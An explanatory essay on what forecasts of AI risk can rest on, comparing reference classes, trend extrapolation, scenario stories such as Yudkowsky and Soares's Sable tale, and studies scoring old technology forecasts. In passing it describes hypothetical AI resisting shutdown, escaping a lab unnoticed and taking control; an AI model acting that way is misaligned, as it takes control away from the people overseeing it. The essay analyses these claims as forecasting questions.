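# How much of the case for AI risk rests on narrative rather than reference classes

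## What can a forecast about AI rest on?

The case for AI risk is a family of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Its proponents usually expect AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did (transformative AI) to arrive within years or a few decades. They also fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Neither event has a precedent, so much of the debate is about what a forecast of either can rest on.

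Critics hold that the case for AI risk rests on storytelling. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is the closest thing to a canonical statement of the case. They write that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of the book's three parts tells the story of an invented AI called Sable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a related statistical objection. They argue that extinction through AI has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough for their outcomes to guide a forecast. Without a reference class there is no base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within the class.

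Defenders of the case for AI risk often agree that no past case fits, but they conclude that a forecaster has to reason about self-improving AI itself. If nothing in history resembles such an AI, they argue, then the long record of failed doomsday prophecies doesn't resemble it either. Yudkowsky made this argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, an essay from around 2010, where he rejected comparisons between the arrival of such an AI and the invention of agriculture, and between himself and the prophet Daniel.

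### The inside view and the outside view

The vocabulary of this dispute goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the standard example is one of Kahneman's own failures. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

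Next he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years, nor of any that had taken more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox's own guess, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on regardless. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. (The 1993 version of the story, which *Kahneman's planning anecdote* quotes at length, has the same figures and dates the project to 1976.)

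The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of its own case, chiefly its plan and its pace so far. The forecast was too optimistic because the first chapters were easier than the rest and because nobody could foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that would delay the work. Fox's answer supplied the outside view, a forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases. This gives what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline using facts about the case. A team slightly worse than average should expect to take slightly longer than seven to ten years, with a slightly higher than 40 percent chance of failure.

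Kahneman says that the accuracy of the outside view here was a fluke and proves nothing, so the argument for it has to rest on more than this case. Kahneman and Lovallo found in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) that none of the several hundred project forecasts he and his colleagues reviewed used a reference class. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the outside view usually gives the more realistic estimate but may miss extreme outcomes that lie beyond all historical precedent. Those who expect an AI takeover think it would be such an outcome.

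Yudkowsky's essay explains why the method works where it does. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also the margin they reported for earlier essays. A new essay resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another, so forecasting it is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many. Yudkowsky objected that people borrow the authority of such experiments for cases that have no comparable set of past examples. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the essay criticised, replied beneath it that the two views lie on a continuum. He cared about how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are, and he considered long chains of inference about the insides of a future machine poorly grounded.

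### Four kinds of reasoning, and a fifth source

"Inside" and "outside" are too coarse to sort the arguments about AI. An earlier scheme by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had six methods, among them causal models, trends, philosophical arguments and the judgement of experts. Most of the well-known arguments fall under four kinds of reasoning:

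- Trend extrapolation carries a measured series, such as cost or task length, forward in time. Example: the computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades, so hardware to match the human brain will be cheap by a year one can calculate.
- Comparison with past cases infers what AI will do from what earlier things did, either by counting outcomes in a reference class or by analogy. Example: farming and industry each made the economy grow far faster than before, so AI may do so too.
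- A scenario narrative is a specific sequence of future events told as a connected story. Example: the tale of Sable, which ends with humanity's ruin.
- A first-principles argument infers its conclusion from general premises about how agents, training or economies work. Example: an AI cannot reach its goal once someone has switched it off, so a capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent that.

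A forecast can also rest on expert judgement, which, unlike the other sources, gives a number without an argument. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) put it at 0.38 percent. Such a number may combine a trend, a base rate, a story and a theory, in proportions that even the forecaster could not state. It can still be useful, because many expert predictions about AI have gaps in their logic and, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, judgement from years of related work may be the best tool available for bridging them. But with no argument to examine, a reader can check only the expert's record. Some researchers now avoid such numbers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for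 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead rates the quality and direction of the evidence, on the ground that exact probabilities could be hard to justify.

Trend extrapolation shows how inconsistently the terms "inside view" and "outside view" have been used. In 2002 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers summarised Kahneman and Tversky's distinction in a passage that Hanson (2005) reproduced in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. They placed both extrapolating trends and constructing scenarios under the inside view. But in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues described the outside view as grouping examples together as instances of one underlying trend.

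Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, made the fullest complaint about the term "outside view". He listed from memory what people in his circle meant by it, including reference classes and trend extrapolation, but also averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and feeling that a claim sounds too weird. One published model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his matching list for "inside view". He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Studies had shown that reference classes improve forecasts, and he was most troubled that people were claiming the same credit for hunches. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the method instead. Others in the same community answered that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that most methods on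 the list are alike in avoiding a causal model of the thing forecast. Even so, evidence that one of these methods improves forecasts does not show that the others do.

### Counting cases and choosing them

A reference class and an analogy both use past cases, and people often pass one off as the other. A reference class includes a count of how similar cases turned out, while an analogy draws on one or a few cases that someone chose for their resemblance. Fox's class was useful because it included the teams that gave up. If Kahneman had asked for an encouraging example, Fox could have named a team that finished, and Kahneman would not have learned about the 40 percent that didn't.

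*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on superintelligence, lists thirteen ways such a system could go wrong and pairs each with precedents where a similar pattern caused serious harm. These precedents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often the pattern leads to harm, because the essay leaves out the cases where nothing bad happened. The critics' comparisons also leave out the contrary cases. Barnett and colleagues observe that cars, planes and electricity became much safer as engineers built successive versions and fixed what went wrong. A base rate would also have to include the technologies for which this process failed or came too late.

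Forecasting by counting past cases still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the reference class. The choice is easy for a rail line because planners have built many in much the same way around the world. For AI, Yudkowsky's essay describes a game of "reference class tennis" in which three players choose different classes, and whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that his was right. One participant on the forum LessWrong put the expectation of a technological singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had come true 0 percent of the time. Hanson put AI among the great accelerations of growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and projected a next phase in which the economy would double every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design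 as a rival to evolution, two changes after which little went on as before.

The choice of reference class can change a forecast by orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff (2023) combined and interpreted a range of classes in different ways and found starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Using a reference class still has an advantage over reporting a hunch, because others can check which cases it includes and how changing the list affects the probability.

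Armstrong and colleagues suggest one way to examine such questions, the "counterfactual resiliency check". They imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still hold. Hanson's series does poorly, because the industrial revolution could plausibly have come much earlier or later. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better, at least while technological civilisation and perhaps free markets persist.

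### Finding the deciding step

Most arguments about AI use more than one kind of reasoning. A reader can classify an argument by writing out its premises, including the unstated ones, labeling each by kind, and then finding the deciding step, which is the premise whose removal would change the conclusion most. Armstrong and colleagues recommend searching for hidden assumptions because it shows where two sides actually disagree, though they concede that the search is more an art than a science.

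Take the claim that AI will automate research by 2030 because task length keeps doubling. The measure behind it is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Written out, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. The time horizon of leading AI systems has doubled at a fairly steady pace (a measured record, stated).
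2. It will go on doubling at that pace until 2030 (trend extrapolation, stated).
3. Success on the test tasks carries over to real research (analogy, unstated).
4. Research breaks up into tasks that an AI can finish, with nothing essential left over (first principles, unstated).

The argument fails if any of its four premises is removed, so removing them one at a time doesn't show which one is decisive. A better test replaces each premise with the closest alternative that an informed critic would defend. If the horizon today is *H* and the doubling time is *d*, the horizon after a time *t* is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Suppose, for round numbers, that the horizon is 16 working hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every six months. After eight doublings, the horizon at the end of 2030 is 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work. If a critic replaces premise 2 with a doubling time of twelve months,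 the horizon at the end of 2030 is only 256 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. It still reaches two years of work by the end of 2034, so the change delays the conclusion by four years.

Suppose we replace premise 3 with the critic's view that test tasks have clear goals and easy grading, whereas much of the work in research lies in choosing the problem and telling a good result from a bad one. If that is right, the horizon on the tests could reach two years, or twenty, without AI taking over research, and the conclusion no longer has a date. The deciding step is therefore an analogy between tests and research, although the claim looks like pure trend extrapolation. (Someone who doubts premise 4 more will put the deciding step there.) Trials of AI on actual research would be direct evidence on whether the analogy holds, but another two years of steady doubling would not make it more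 or less likely to hold.

Sceptical arguments can be analysed in the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk into numbered premises, and labels each as factual, definitional or evaluative and as explicit or implicit. Andreessen explicitly states that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and implicitly assumes that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary and that the arguments for them are unfalsifiable. No premise in the reconstruction of this argument counts past cases or extends a trend, so it is a first-principles argument, largely about what counts as science. Its conclusion is that the arguments for existential risk are unfounded speculation. A further premise would be needed to show that existential catastrophe is improbable.

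The procedure has to distinguish stories that illustrate an argument from stories that the argument depends on. A story is an illustration if the premises have support elsewhere, so the story could be deleted without weakening them. The argument depends on the story if some premise is supported only by events in the story. For example, a reader might conclude that an AI is likely to escape from a laboratory unnoticed just because one does so in the story.

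Yudkowsky and Soares claim only the modest role for Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of their book's online supplement, they write that the arguments in Part I "ultimately carry the case". In *Resources for Part II* they say that the scenario is not a prediction and that each added choice makes any particular path less likely. They do predict the endpoint, because they think almost all paths lead there. They grant that ten stories or a hundred would be more convincing, but one story cannot show that almost all paths lead to the same end, so that claim has to rest on the arguments in Part I.

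Barnett and colleagues direct much of their complaint about storytelling at the book's central chapter, on why AI systems would end up with goals that nobody intended, so relying on that argument does not answer the complaint. They count some 800 words of dialogue between two aliens in the chapter, more than 1,400 on an invented company, and next to no empirical research. The support they do find is an analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes and produced creatures who love ice cream. By this analogy, training an AI will also produce preferences that its makers did not foresee. Barnett and colleagues reply with another analogy. They say training is closer to how a brain learns within a lifetime, and that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it as well. The book's argument does not depend on the story of Sable, but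 each side uses its analogy to support a premise, and without the analogy it would have to defend that premise some other way.

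## Which methods did best when old technology forecasts were scored?

Researchers can test a kind of reasoning by collecting old forecasts that relied on it and checking what happened. Only a handful of studies have done this for technology on any scale. In the largest comparisons, trend extrapolation beat expert opinion, and in one it also beat scenarios. But these studies compare forecasts that different people made about different questions, so a method may look good because its users chose easier ones.

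Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, coded forecasts on nine attributes and found that only two, method and time span, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short forecasts did better than long ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded by this rule, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones.

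Experts' one advantage in this sample was that the events they predicted happened more often than those predicted by other methods, though not necessarily on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This would matter for AI risk because forecasting transformative AI is largely about when it will arrive, while forecasting an AI takeover is about whether it will happen at all.

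Carie Mullins, a co-author, also expanded the collection for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numeric trends again beat those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. The team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so much of the variation must have come from chance or from something they had not recorded.

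### Forecasts of ten years or more

Most arguments about AI risk look further ahead than the typical technology forecast. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, therefore applied a similar procedure to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to space travel. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose the documents, which date from 1964 to 2000. They include *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA outlooks, several United Nations projections and *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and managed to check 435. These are the results for the five methods with more than ten checked forecasts each:

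| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

These categories only partly match the kinds of reasoning in the AI debate. None covers arguments from first principles or forecasts that count outcomes in a reference class. The scenario category consists of single claims the team took from scenario studies, such as a figure for the labour force in 2000. The 30 percent is therefore a success rate for single claims, not for whole stories, which make many such claims.

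Mullins used Fisher's exact test to compare the methods' success rates. The test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods had the same success rate. After she removed 12 outliers, this probability was 0.009 for quantitative trends against scenarios and 0.0001 against experts. It was 0.10 against models and 0.31 against qualitative trends, so chance could explain those gaps. Qualitative trends beat experts (0.009) but did not clearly beat scenarios (0.17).

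The evidence on timing is weaker. Among forecasts whose events happened, quantitative trends missed the date by 5.4 years on average, models by 5.0, scenarios by 6.7 and experts by 10.1. Mullins reports that the errors of quantitative trends were significantly smaller than those of scenarios. But she used an improvised test that subtracts the lower end of one confidence interval from the lower end of the other, then does the same with the upper ends. This can produce a "significant" gap even when the intervals overlap, as they do here (4.3 to 6.6 years for quantitative trends, 5.1 to 8.4 for scenarios). A standard test in her appendix gives a p-value of 0.89 for the same comparison, although the data do not meet that test's assumptions either.

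Mullins also says that every method beat a random guess, which by her estimate would succeed 21 percent of the time. Her test doesn't support this claim for experts. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and counted any that didn't as better. Expert sourcing therefore counted as better than guessing with a success rate of 17 percent. When she includes the outliers in the appendix, the rate drops to 15 percent, which is significantly worse than guessing.

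The scoring rule also makes long forecasts look better than they are. The leeway it allows grows with the time span, so a random guess is more likely to succeed on a longer forecast. By Mullins's formula, the chance is 12 percent at ten years and 32 percent at thirty. Actual success rates hardly changed with the span: 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 37 percent beyond 20. She concluded that no time span was more accurate than another. But ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as a random guess would, while those of around thirty years did little better than one. This agrees with the decline that Fye and colleagues found.

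The two studies still found different success rates for long-term forecasts under the same 30 percent rule, with 14 percent in one sample and more than 30 percent in the other. Mullins worked on both studies, so the gap most likely comes from differences in the documents they sampled.

### Few documents, different subjects

Forecasts from one document share authors, assumptions and a date, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The comparison between quantitative trends and scenarios covers 213 forecasts but only seven documents. Among the quantitative trend forecasts, 19 of the 28 in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded (68 percent), compared with 17 of 40 in a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations (43 percent) and 2 of 10 in a study of agriculture by the UN's food agency (20 percent). Without the NASA document, the success rate of quantitative trends falls to 38 percent,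 the same as for models.

The four scenario documents had success rates between 25 and 38 percent. *The Year 2000* did best, with 12 successes out of 32 forecasts. *Facing the Future*, a 1979 report from the OECD (a group of rich industrial countries), did worst, with 19 out of 76. It also supplied more than half of the scenario forecasts, so the combined success rate depends mostly on its record.

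When each document counts as a single observation, the three quantitative documents average 43 percent and the four scenario documents 31 percent. There are 35 ways to choose three documents from the seven, and eight of them give an average at least as high as that of the quantitative documents. If the method made no difference, the probability of such a gap would therefore be 8/35, or about 0.23, compared with 0.009 when every forecast counts separately. Seven documents are too few to show much about either method, and even if every quantitative document had beaten every scenario document, the probability would have been 1/35, or about 0.03.

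For experts the problem is worse, because 60 of their 61 forecasts come from a single report. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote it in 1964 for RAND, an American research institute. Some of its forecasts were too loosely worded for the checkers to tell what would count as success. For example, Gordon and Helmer predicted that the military would use a lightweight rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. The forecasts were also unusually long-range. Nearly a quarter had spans of more than 35 years, and all of those failed. It is therefore unclear whether the 16 percent reflects expert judgement in general or this one report.

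The methods also covered different mixes of subjects. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate, 18 percent, compared with 41 percent for population. About half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and a tenth from quantitative methods. By those proportions, economics made up more than a third of the scenario forecasts but about a ninth of the quantitative ones. The difference in subjects therefore probably explains some of the gap in success rates between the two methods.

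Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, found another fault in the scoring. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). NASA predicted in 1975 that its deep-space network would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. The checkers marked this as wrong by 13 years because the network already had them in 1972. Another forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would be in work in 1990. This was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5 percent, but the forecast failed because the share had first reached 55 percent in 1985.

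The rule suits forecasts of inventions, which have a first date, better than forecasts of quantities that rise and fall. The Canadian forecast appears to come from the OECD's scenario report, so the rule may have penalised scenarios more than other methods. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks the forecasts it collected would be worth scoring again by other means.

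### Experts in other samples

The second study did not support the earlier finding that experts are good at predicting whether an event will happen. Excluding outliers, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts that Mullins checked (33 percent) came true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends (67 percent). Nearly all of these expert forecasts come from the RAND report, so the result doesn't refute the earlier study, but it leaves little reason to rely on that finding.

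Japan's science ministry provides a larger sample of expert forecasts. Every five years it surveys specialists about advances that might happen over the following thirty. The surveys use the Delphi method, which the RAND report had helped to introduce. Experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from a Japanese research institute, reports that about 70 percent of the advances in the first five surveys, held between 1970 and 1991, had happened at least in part. But the share that had fully happened some twenty years after each survey fell from 28 percent for the first to 10 percent for the fifth.

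These results look good or bad depending on how much credit a partial success deserves. They also can't be compared directly with the RAND report's 16 percent, because a topic counted as realised even if it arrived long before or after the experts expected.

A smaller test of expert scenarios avoided much of this ambiguity. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 short scenarios about mental health care in the United States and predicted that nine would come true and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions proved right thirty years later. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence that experts can sometimes predict whether a development will happen. The design is better than most because it also tested predictions that something would not happen.

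### Computing and everything else

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) compared forecasts on different subjects made by the same people using the same method. Eight specialists graded a hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had listed in *The Year 2000* as very likely by the end of the century. The grades ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

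In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and digging got the worst grades. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list and found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 percent had come close.

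Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker than that these innovations would happen by 2000. But their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds of between one to five and five to one. The top of that range is a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the main hundred were even more likely. On this reading, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

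Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but at most half were correct in any other field. This gap of at least 30 points, within one list by the same forecasters, is larger than the 18-point gap between quantitative trends and scenarios in Mullins's study. The choice of subject can therefore greatly distort a comparison of methods. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

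Albright's explanation was that by 1967 the technologies behind computing and communication had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, and that this continued. This supports extrapolating trends, but only where a lasting trend exists. Extrapolation would not have helped with human hibernation, where there was no progress to extrapolate. Backtests of cost data can show more directly how long such trends last.

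Kott and Perconti judged long-range forecasts more favourably, using a more generous rule. They collected 81 forecasts, made mostly in the 1990s, of the military technology that would exist by 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them. A technology counted if a finished prototype had passed its tests, if someone offered it for sale, or if any military in the world used it, even experimentally. Forecasts could also earn partial credit. Overall accuracy was "quite high", but it differed strongly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects.

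A forecast counted as a full success here even if the technology arrived long before 2020, whereas many such forecasts would have failed under the 30 percent rule because the technology arrived too early. The list also contained forecasts of what would exist but did little to test whether forecasters could tell which technologies would fail to appear. Kott and Perconti made success harder, however, by deleting qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" and grading the bare claim.

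One of Kott and Perconti's five sources was a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters. It contributed 12 forecasts, and the graders scored those but not the plot. Kott and Perconti call the accuracy of some of them uncanny and suggest that it came from Peters's work as an army intelligence officer. A story can therefore contain good forecasts of technology, but if their explanation is right, the accuracy came from what Peters knew about the subject, and telling the forecasts as a story added nothing to it.

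### Famous futurists

Critics of speculation about AI often point to the poor record of futurists. They argue that if people can't predict the long-run future, they should ignore theories about it and work on reducing suffering today. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discusses this objection on his blog Cold Takes. He searched widely for systematic evidence and found little. He reads the record more favourably than the critics do, but his main point is that it is hard to judge.

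By one widely repeated count, 86 percent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions were right, but a stricter grader who went through the same list accepted only 7 percent. By similar standards, the futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. The programmer Steve Yegge, writing about his own industry, scored about 50 percent. In this comparison, the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and studied their past mistakes, while the famous futurists applied a few big ideas to every subject.

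The comparison has a serious weakness because the futurists came from an existing list, while the grader picked the accurate forecasters from memory, already knowing that they had done well. Yegge's forecasts also mostly covered the next five to ten years. Domain knowledge probably helps, but a fair test would require choosing the forecasters before anyone knew their results.

Kurzweil presents his predictions as extrapolations of exponential growth, so his record is also a reason for caution about trend forecasts. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. The success rates for quantitative trends in the larger studies mostly come from institutions such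 as NASA and the United Nations, so they don't apply to every forecaster who cites exponential growth.

### Why the scores teach so little

Muehlhauser had hoped such studies would show how far Open Philanthropy should trust its own long-range forecasts, but in his 2019 article he concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, the RAND report predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A grader would have to decide whether to count a program that did well only on intelligence tests, or one that beat people at chess.

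Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources of population figures, but neither covered that year, and the count also depends on where each city's boundary is drawn. Studies have to leave out forecasts that nobody can check, and those that remain may not be typical. Mullins's team dropped 326 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, partly for lack of information and partly for lack of time.

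Old forecasts also rarely state a probability. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50 percent chance, but a bad one if they were 90 percent sure. Without stated probabilities, researchers can't compute a Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts. They can only count successes, which rewards obvious predictions, such as that vacuum cleaners will still exist next year.

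A baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight-line projection of past data, would correct for this, but hardly any of the old exercises included one. The studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins used random guesses, which Muehlhauser did not find a convincing substitute. A random guess at the date cannot serve as a baseline for a claim that something will never happen, or that Africa's population will grow at a certain rate over 35 years.

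The original forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy, since most exercises had no plan to check the results. Even a fair scoring of clear forecasts would not show that the method caused the accuracy. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign methods to forecasters, give them the same questions and wait ten years or more.

Philip Tetlock's work comes closest to avoiding these problems. His early study asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions about politics and economics. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by only about 16 for longer forecasts. But most of the longer forecasts looked only three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005.

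Tetlock had also chosen questions that had base rates, such as whether a governing party would keep its majority. Muehlhauser was unsure how much Tetlock's results applied to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, which rarely had clear base rates and sometimes concerned events that had never happened.

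## How far ahead do technology trends hold?

Researchers can test trend extrapolation with a backtest, which avoids the vague wording and missing probabilities of old forecasts. They pick a date in the past, fit their method to the data available at that date, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecasts with what happened. A computer can repeat this for thousands of dates and spans. The comparison is fair only if the forecast uses no data from after the chosen date. A curve fitted to the whole record will seem to predict its last ten years well, because those years were used to fit it.

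Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, read 327 articles in full and kept only the 25 that described their methods and data clearly and tested their forecasts on data held back from the fitting. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran such a test on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. They also derived a formula for how large a forecast's error is likely to be.

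### A random walk with a slope

If a cost falls by about the same percentage every year, its logarithm falls along a straight line. Real costs stray from the line, and a forecaster has to decide what happens next. One option is to treat each deviation as temporary, so that the cost soon returns to the old line. Farmer and Lafond treat deviations as permanent, so that next year's change starts from wherever the cost is now. This gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short spans. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, their basic model is

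*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative for a falling cost, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's value plus *τ* times an estimate of *μ*, which is the average of the last *m* yearly changes. That average equals the last value minus the first, divided by *m*, so the years in between don't affect the forecast, and an unusual cost in the first or last year skews all of it.

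The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up after the forecast date and contribute *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The estimated slope is also off by some amount, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together they give

variance of the error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The slope term is larger whenever *τ* exceeds *m*, meaning the forecast period is longer than the data record. For a twenty-year forecast, the bracket equals 100 with five yearly changes, 32 with thirty-three, and 20 with an infinitely long record. Measuring more often, such as monthly over the same five years, wouldn't help because the slope would still depend only on the first and last values.

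In the actual data, shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, which makes errors larger. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next. The variance becomes

*K*² [−2*θ* + (1 + 2*θ*(*m* − 1)/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] / (1 + *θ*²)

The table below applies this formula to a technology as volatile as solar modules (*K* = 0.15), with *θ* = 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors. A factor of 2 means the actual cost should lie between half and twice the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

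| Yearly changes used | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 33 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Over five years, the length of the record makes little difference. Over twenty, a short record more than doubles the factor. The top row is also too optimistic, because it treats *K* as known, and five changes give a poor estimate of it. (Six years of data is roughly what *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had for AI time horizons, and it warns that real forecasts will have larger errors than its extrapolation.)

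### What the backtest found

Farmer and Lafond mostly used five yearly changes per forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast span much as the formula implies. Without the carry-over of shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The match is less impressive than it looks, because they chose *θ* to produce it. Averaging estimates from the individual series gave a *θ* of only 0.25, which their tests rejected. But one value of *θ* had to fit all twenty spans, and it could easily have failed to.

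They also tried longer records, of up to 16 changes, and the errors shrank about as much as they should if slopes stay constant, so old data still helped predict the future. Over spans longer than 11 years, progress seemed to tend to be slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

Steep trends were the least predictable. Across the 53 technologies, *K* rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by more than half in an average year, but its *K* was 0.83, so a typical shock could more than double or more than halve the cost relative to the trend.

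Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly price changes. The price had been falling by about 10 percent a year and was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They gave a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a median forecast for 2030 of about $0.15 per watt, with a 95 percent range from $0.02 to $1.18.

Part of this forecast can now be checked. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of modules in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt, or roughly 23 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. The formula's median for 2023 is 30 cents, so costs fell a little faster than forecast. The outcome is well within one standard deviation of the median, but that range is wide, from 15 to 62 cents, and a single technology can't show whether the width was right.

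### Models against experts

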